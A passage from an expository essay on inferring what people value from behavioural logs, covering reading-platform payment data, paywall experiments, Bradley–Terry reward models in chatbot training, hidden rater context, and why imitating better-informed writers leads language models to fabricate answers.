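Fixed types, such as people with large vehicles, are plausible, but the trip records don't identify drivers, so an analyst can't follow one driver from trip to trip. Rational expectations are plausible for commuters, who drive the same roads every day, but less so for visitors. An unexpected road closure could serve as an instrument for which road a driver ends up on, as long as the conditions that caused the closure don't also affect the later turns. The company could create better variation by randomising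 the order of the routes it lists, although some drivers would read the top position as advice. The most useful additions to the log would be the routes and times the app displayed, live traffic and, with permission, the type of vehicle.

### Readers who pay, wait or leave

A log of purchases seems to reflect what people value more closely than a log of movements does. In *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) study 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform that publishes fiction in episodes. After each episode, a reader can pay for the next one, wait until it becomes free, or leave. The recorded state includes the text.

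Their method extends adversarial IRL, which trains two models against each other. One is a policy that imitates the readers. The other is a classifier that tries to tell the readers' steps from the policy's, using the score

f(x,a,x′) = r(x,a) + β h(x′) − h(x),

where r is the reward and h is a shaping term that stands for future value. The classifier's probability that a step came from a real reader is exp f / (exp f + π(a|x)). When it can no longer do better than a coin toss, f must equal log π(a|x).

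This leaves the usual ambiguity between r and h. Rawat and Rust explain that Lee and colleagues remove it by assuming that leaving has zero value and permanently ends the decision process. This gives h(x) = −log π(leave|x), as in the earlier calculation for taxi drivers who stop for the day.

Suppose 10 per cent of readers leave after episode 5 and 20 per cent leave after episode 6. If we ignore discounting and the option to wait, h is 2.30 after episode 5 and 1.61 after episode 6. Reading episode 6 is therefore worth about 0.59 more than leaving (ln 0.9 + 2.30 − 1.61).

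The result depends on the assumption that leaving is worth zero at every point in the story. If episode 5 ends on a cliffhanger and stopping there leaves people with a nagging curiosity worth −1, then h should be 1.30 and reading episode 6 is worth −0.41. People would then be reading an episode they don't enjoy because stopping would be worse. The log is the same in both cases, but a platform that relied on the first calculation would conclude that readers like cliffhangers and commission more of them.

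*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) presents a theoretical model of a platform that wants to maximise its users' utility but observes only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences. In the model, some users have long sessions but get very little from them, and changes to the platform can raise engagement steadily until people abruptly quit. Payment is somewhat better evidence than time spent, but it has the same weakness, since a reader may also pay to end the suspense. Yan and Miller (2026), in *Engagement vs. Commitment*, find that what makes people engage with a news site does not necessarily make them willing to pay for it.

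### Hidden differences between readers

Lee and colleagues use a mixture model to allow for fixed types of reader. Two types, which they call "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", account for most reading and nearly all purchases. The labels don't explain the behaviour they describe, since someone may wait because they are patient, are short of money, or don't expect the next episode to be good. A reader who waits this week and pays after payday doesn't fit a fixed type.

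The documentation for econirl's *AIRL-Het*, an open-source version of the method, lists the usual conditions for a mixture and adds that leaving must be worth zero for every type in every state. In a test on simulated readers of two types, the software assigned 89.5 per cent of readers to the correct type. It then used the estimated rewards to choose policies for altered conditions. The worst loss from using estimated instead of true rewards was 0.015 when a known addition was made to the reward and 0.119 when the transitions changed. Changed transitions were therefore the harder case, even in a simulation with known types.

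It is doubtful that first-time readers have rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that the decision to continue depends on what the reader believes about the next episode, and that nobody knows how to specify that belief. Lee and colleagues' method, like other model-free methods, assumes that readers' expectations are right on average, but a disappointing episode may have attracted readers because they expected something better. *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024) uses language models to represent what readers expect, and notes that logs of real stories can be used to test this assumption. It also warns that readers choose which books to start and whether to continue. The people still reading at episode 50 are mostly those who liked the first 49, just as the engines that reach high mileage are mostly sturdy ones.

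Changes that the platform makes for its own reasons are more informative. *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, by Lee, Kumar and Sudhir, studies cuts in waiting times that affected 10,000 series and more than a million users. Shorter waits led people to read more. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic ones could reduce paid reading, because people who would otherwise have paid waited instead. Strong cliffhangers reduced this loss. The paper compares changes in the affected series with changes in similar series, so its results still depend on the two groups having followed the same trend beforehand.

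*What do news readers want?*, by Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer, uses a similar source of variation in the complete web traffic and subscription histories of an American newspaper's readers from 2020 to 2024. A paywall appears at nearly random moments, and the reader must subscribe to continue. If the timing is unrelated to the reader's interest, researchers can use it to separate willingness to pay from the habit of clicking.

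Rawat and Rust also report that the model of Lee, Sudhir and Wang, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group behaved in a field experiment. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to ordinary reading, because a pattern based only on habit would often break when conditions change. But it supports the model only for the kind of change the experiment made. Two reward functions can imply the same response to prices but differ on whether readers are glad to have read the story. To find out, the platform could ask a random sample of readers the next day, and also ask whether they stopped because of boredom, money or lack of time.

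### Ratings and the Bradley–Terry model

Companies that train chatbots do ask people for their opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the probability of choosing answer a over answer b is

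P(a over b) = exp r(a) / [exp r(a) + exp r(b)].

Under the softmax rule for a single choice between two options, if raters prefer one answer to another 73 per cent of the time, its reward is higher by 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt alone to the reward doesn't change comparisons between answers to the same prompt. This is harmless if the chatbot only chooses between answers and never the prompt.

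Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study choices that also depend on hidden context, which they define as anything that affects a rating but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, which instructions they followed and what they noticed. They prove that if every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, the learned reward ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the others.

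Suppose people ask for help with a broken program, and there are three possible answers. Six in ten raters are beginners, and each rater always picks the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Value to beginners (60%) | Value to experienced users (40%) | Average value | Borda count | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full walk-through | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 1.24 |
| Short fix | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% | 1.55 |
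| Link to the manual | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | 0 |

The walk-through has by far the highest average value, and 60 per cent of raters prefer it to either alternative. But the short fix has the highest learned reward, because every rater prefers it to the link. If the company removed the link from the comparisons, the walk-through would come first. So the ranking of two good answers can depend on how often raters compare them with a bad one.

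A simple majority can cause the same problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. If 80 per cent of its users come from high-income families, most ratings will favour leaving out a grant for low-income students, even though the majority gains only a little from this and the minority loses a great deal. Comparisons show which answer a person prefers but not by how much, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone can always rank answers by their average value to users.

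They also show that the order is right if the hidden part of the value varies independently, and in the same way, for every answer. The hidden part is then essentially the private shock of the standard model. Differences in taste and expertise don't behave like this, because they make some answers more valuable and others less valuable to a group of people.

### Detecting disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context by estimating a range of values for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that hidden context matters for that answer. They tested this on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reward helpfulness and the other half harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which criterion applied.

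In one version of the method, the recorded text explained 89 per cent of the variation in value for the helpfulness half and 77 per cent for the harmlessness half, but only 53 per cent for the two combined. The drop shows that the method detected the missing instruction.

The mixture of instructions affected how reward models judged answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected such prompts and paired a harmful answer with a safe one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. Another version of their method, which estimates a range of scores for each answer, preferred it 32 per cent of the time when they used the average score, but 13 per cent when they used the low end of the range. The model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons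 stayed at 66 per cent.

A cautious score suits harmful answers, because someone objects to them strongly. It would work poorly for the broken program, where the walk-through is worth 10 to some people and nothing to others, because it would mark the walk-through down for being so valuable to beginners. Like estimated types, the width of the range also doesn't show whether raters differ in taste or in knowledge.

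### Who chose the question

A company can draw both answers that a rater compares at random from the same chatbot, so the differences between them don't depend on the rater. But people who use a chatbot for their own purposes choose what to ask, and their reasons for asking also affect which answer they prefer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and are happier with technical answers. Suppose experts write 80 per cent of the specialised prompts and 20 per cent of the everyday ones, and that a technical answer is worth 1 unit more than a plain one to experts and 1 unit less to everyone else. Technical answers then win 64 per cent of comparisons on specialised prompts, and a reward model learns to favour them for such questions. When a patient newly diagnosed with a rare disease asks about it, the chatbot gives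 a technical answer, although patients prefer a plain one 73 per cent of the time.

Randomising the answers doesn't solve this, because it reveals only the average preferences of the people who ask a given question, not what someone else would want from an answer to it. Randomising the questions would separate experts' preferences from patients', since both groups would then rate answers to the same mix of questions.

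Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated the problem with an expanded version of the same helpfulness and harmlessness data, in which every pair has artificial labels for both standards. They varied how closely the type of prompt matched the rater's aim. When the two always matched in training, the reward models did well on new pairs of the same kind. When a rater with one aim judged a prompt typical of the other, the models got just under 55 per cent right, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Accuracy on these mismatched cases rose as the training data included more of them.

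Two changes to the model's design also helped. The first used shared features of the text with a separate output for each aim. The second added a penalty whenever those features could be used to guess the rater's aim, to discourage the model from treating the type of prompt as a reason for the preference. Both improved on the simplest design when the data included some mismatched cases, but neither could compensate for their absence. All three models were also given each rater's aim, which real datasets seldom include.

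In a separate experiment on features of the answers themselves, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined an artificial reward that gave a quarter of its weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions. As the correlation between the two in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, the reward model's accuracy fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent on similar data, but from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent on data where the correlation was negative. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so a reward model can pass an ordinary test without having learned which of the two qualities people care about.

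*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem with length, bullet points and a confident tone, which reward models learn to favour because they accompany good answers in the data. It proposes instruments as the remedy, but a suitable one is hard to find. Randomly choosing which chatbot writes an answer would change its quality, length and tone together, so the choice would violate exclusion as an instrument for any one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest deliberately changing particular features of an answer, as in the earlier idea of varying length while keeping accuracy the same.

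### What raters lose when the question is random

Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding partly by replacing the person whose purpose matters with someone who has to imagine it, a drawback that the causal diagrams don't show. Someone who asks about their own lease knows what it says, what the landlord promised and whether they want to move out, but a paid rater randomly assigned the same question knows none of this. A sensible compromise would be to let people write their own questions, have them state their purpose in a sentence, and ask both the writers and randomly assigned raters to judge the same answers. Consistent differences between the two groups would show where the purpose matters.

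Ratings also depend on raters' beliefs, because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has run the code or followed the advice. Suppose a correct answer is worth 4 units to a rater, and a confident tone raises their estimate that it is correct from 50 to 75 per cent. The tone then adds 1 unit to the answer's apparent value, even if confident answers are no more accurate than hesitant ones. An analyst who assumes rational expectations will conclude either that confident answers are more accurate or that people like confidence for its own sake. The analyst could detect the mistake by asking raters how likely the answer is to be correct, or by having them rate it again after trying it.

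Random variation is the easiest of the economists' assumptions to satisfy here, at least for the answers. Fixed types are reasonable for lasting differences between raters, such as strictness or expertise, if the company keeps an anonymous code for each rater. Conditional independence may be acceptable for separate comparisons once the type is known, but not for messages within a conversation, because they share a purpose. Rational expectations are reasonable for things a rater can see at once, such as whether a poem rhymes, but not for whether a drug is safe.

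### Writers who looked it up

Before a chatbot learns from ratings, it learns to imitate human-written text. The writers often knew things that the text doesn't explain. For example, an encyclopaedia article may give a poet's birthplace without showing that the writer looked it up in a biography. A model trained to continue the article learns that a place name comes next, whether or not it has the information to predict which one.

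Suppose a set of questions asks which of ten towns various minor poets came from. The people writing the training answers look up each poet, give the right town 95 per cent of the time, and otherwise say that the records don't show it. If a model that knows nothing about these poets imitates those frequencies, it will name a town 95 per cent of the time, and one in ten of the towns it names will be right. More than 85 per cent of its answers will be false, although the training data contained no false answers.

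If a correct answer scores 1 and a false one scores −2, the writers average 0.95 per question and the model averages about −1.6. The model would score higher if it always answered "I don't know". It copies how often the writers assert something but lacks the knowledge that made them right, a problem that resembles the example of the driver's tail light. Once the model has named a town, it may also treat its own statement as evidence, which is the self-delusion described earlier.

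Inferring a reward from the text wouldn't help. Under the softmax rule, the writers seem to value answering over admitting ignorance by ln 19, or about 2.9 units. But writers who had the biography never had to choose between guessing and admitting ignorance, so those who hate to mislead would produce the same text as those who hardly mind. The text therefore doesn't show how bad they think a false answer is.

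Imitation can also cause the opposite error. If the model has information about a poet's birthplace that the writer lacked, it learns by imitation to say that it doesn't know.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

How serious this is depends on whether a model can distinguish facts it has learned from those it hasn't. In a 2023 lecture, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that large models represent some of their uncertainty internally and that fine-tuning can train them to use or ignore it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as sample answers written by people. If the examples contain only facts the model has already learned, it can learn to state what its earlier training supports, but examples containing new facts train it to make claims that training doesn't support.

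Gekhman and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2024. They checked which questions a language model could already answer, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early avoided most of this decline. The result supports the warning about unfamiliar facts, but the experiment mainly measured the loss of existing knowledge rather than a failure to admit ignorance.

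An experiment by Katie Kang and colleagues in the same year comes closer to Schulman's claim. They changed the answers to unfamiliar questions in the fine-tuning data. Models trained with "I don't know" as the answer tended to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions too, while models trained with specific facts as answers responded with similar-looking guesses. The models could therefore distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones to some degree, and the training examples determined how they answered the unfamiliar ones.

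Also in 2024, Lin and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for fine-tuning a model. The model had written one set from memory and the other with access to retrieved documents. The second set was more accurate, but training on it produced a model that made more factual errors when writing without documents. This is perhaps the cleanest demonstration of the problem, because the better-informed demonstrator was the same model and differed only in whether it had the documents.

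Other work suggests that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts isn't the main cause of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models should be expected to make errors even before fine-tuning, and even if the training text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model trained to match that text should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The people who wrote the text knew those birthdays, so the argument about better-informed writers also applies to training before fine-tuning. Kalai and colleagues also argued that fabrication persists because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

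There is also evidence that models can learn to decline questions they can't answer reliably. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined the internal workings of the company's chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declined to answer questions about people by default. Signals that the model recognised a name suppressed this default, so it could fabricate an answer when the name was familiar but the requested fact was not. Imitating informed writers therefore doesn't make fabrication unavoidable, although training a model to decline may rely on an imperfect sign of whether it can answer correctly.

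### Recording what the writer knew

Conditional independence fails badly for text. One source can inform every sentence of an article, and the writer still knows in the last paragraph what they knew in the first. Fixed types are more plausible over a short period, because a chemist writes as a chemist throughout. But much text has no reliable record of its author, and the same person may be an expert on one topic and a beginner on the next. Rational expectations would require writers' beliefs to be right on average, but many people share the same misconceptions.

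Few instruments are available for text gathered from the internet. People who commission text can create one by giving reference material to a random half of the writers. Differences between the halves would show which statements depend on having the source. The exclusion restriction might fail for style, since writers who have the source may copy its tone as well as its facts.

It would help to keep writers' sources and have the writers mark which statements they remembered, looked up or guessed. If the model will have the same sources when it answers, it can learn to rely on them. If it won't, whether it should answer depends on how reliably it can do so without them, not on how confident the writer was. A trainer can test this before fine-tuning by asking the model each question several times, and can replace the written answer with "I don't know" where the model consistently fails. The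 trainer can also reward the model's own answers, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −2 for a false answer, so that answering scores higher on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above two thirds. Both methods have to be repeated for each new model, because models differ in which facts they have learned.
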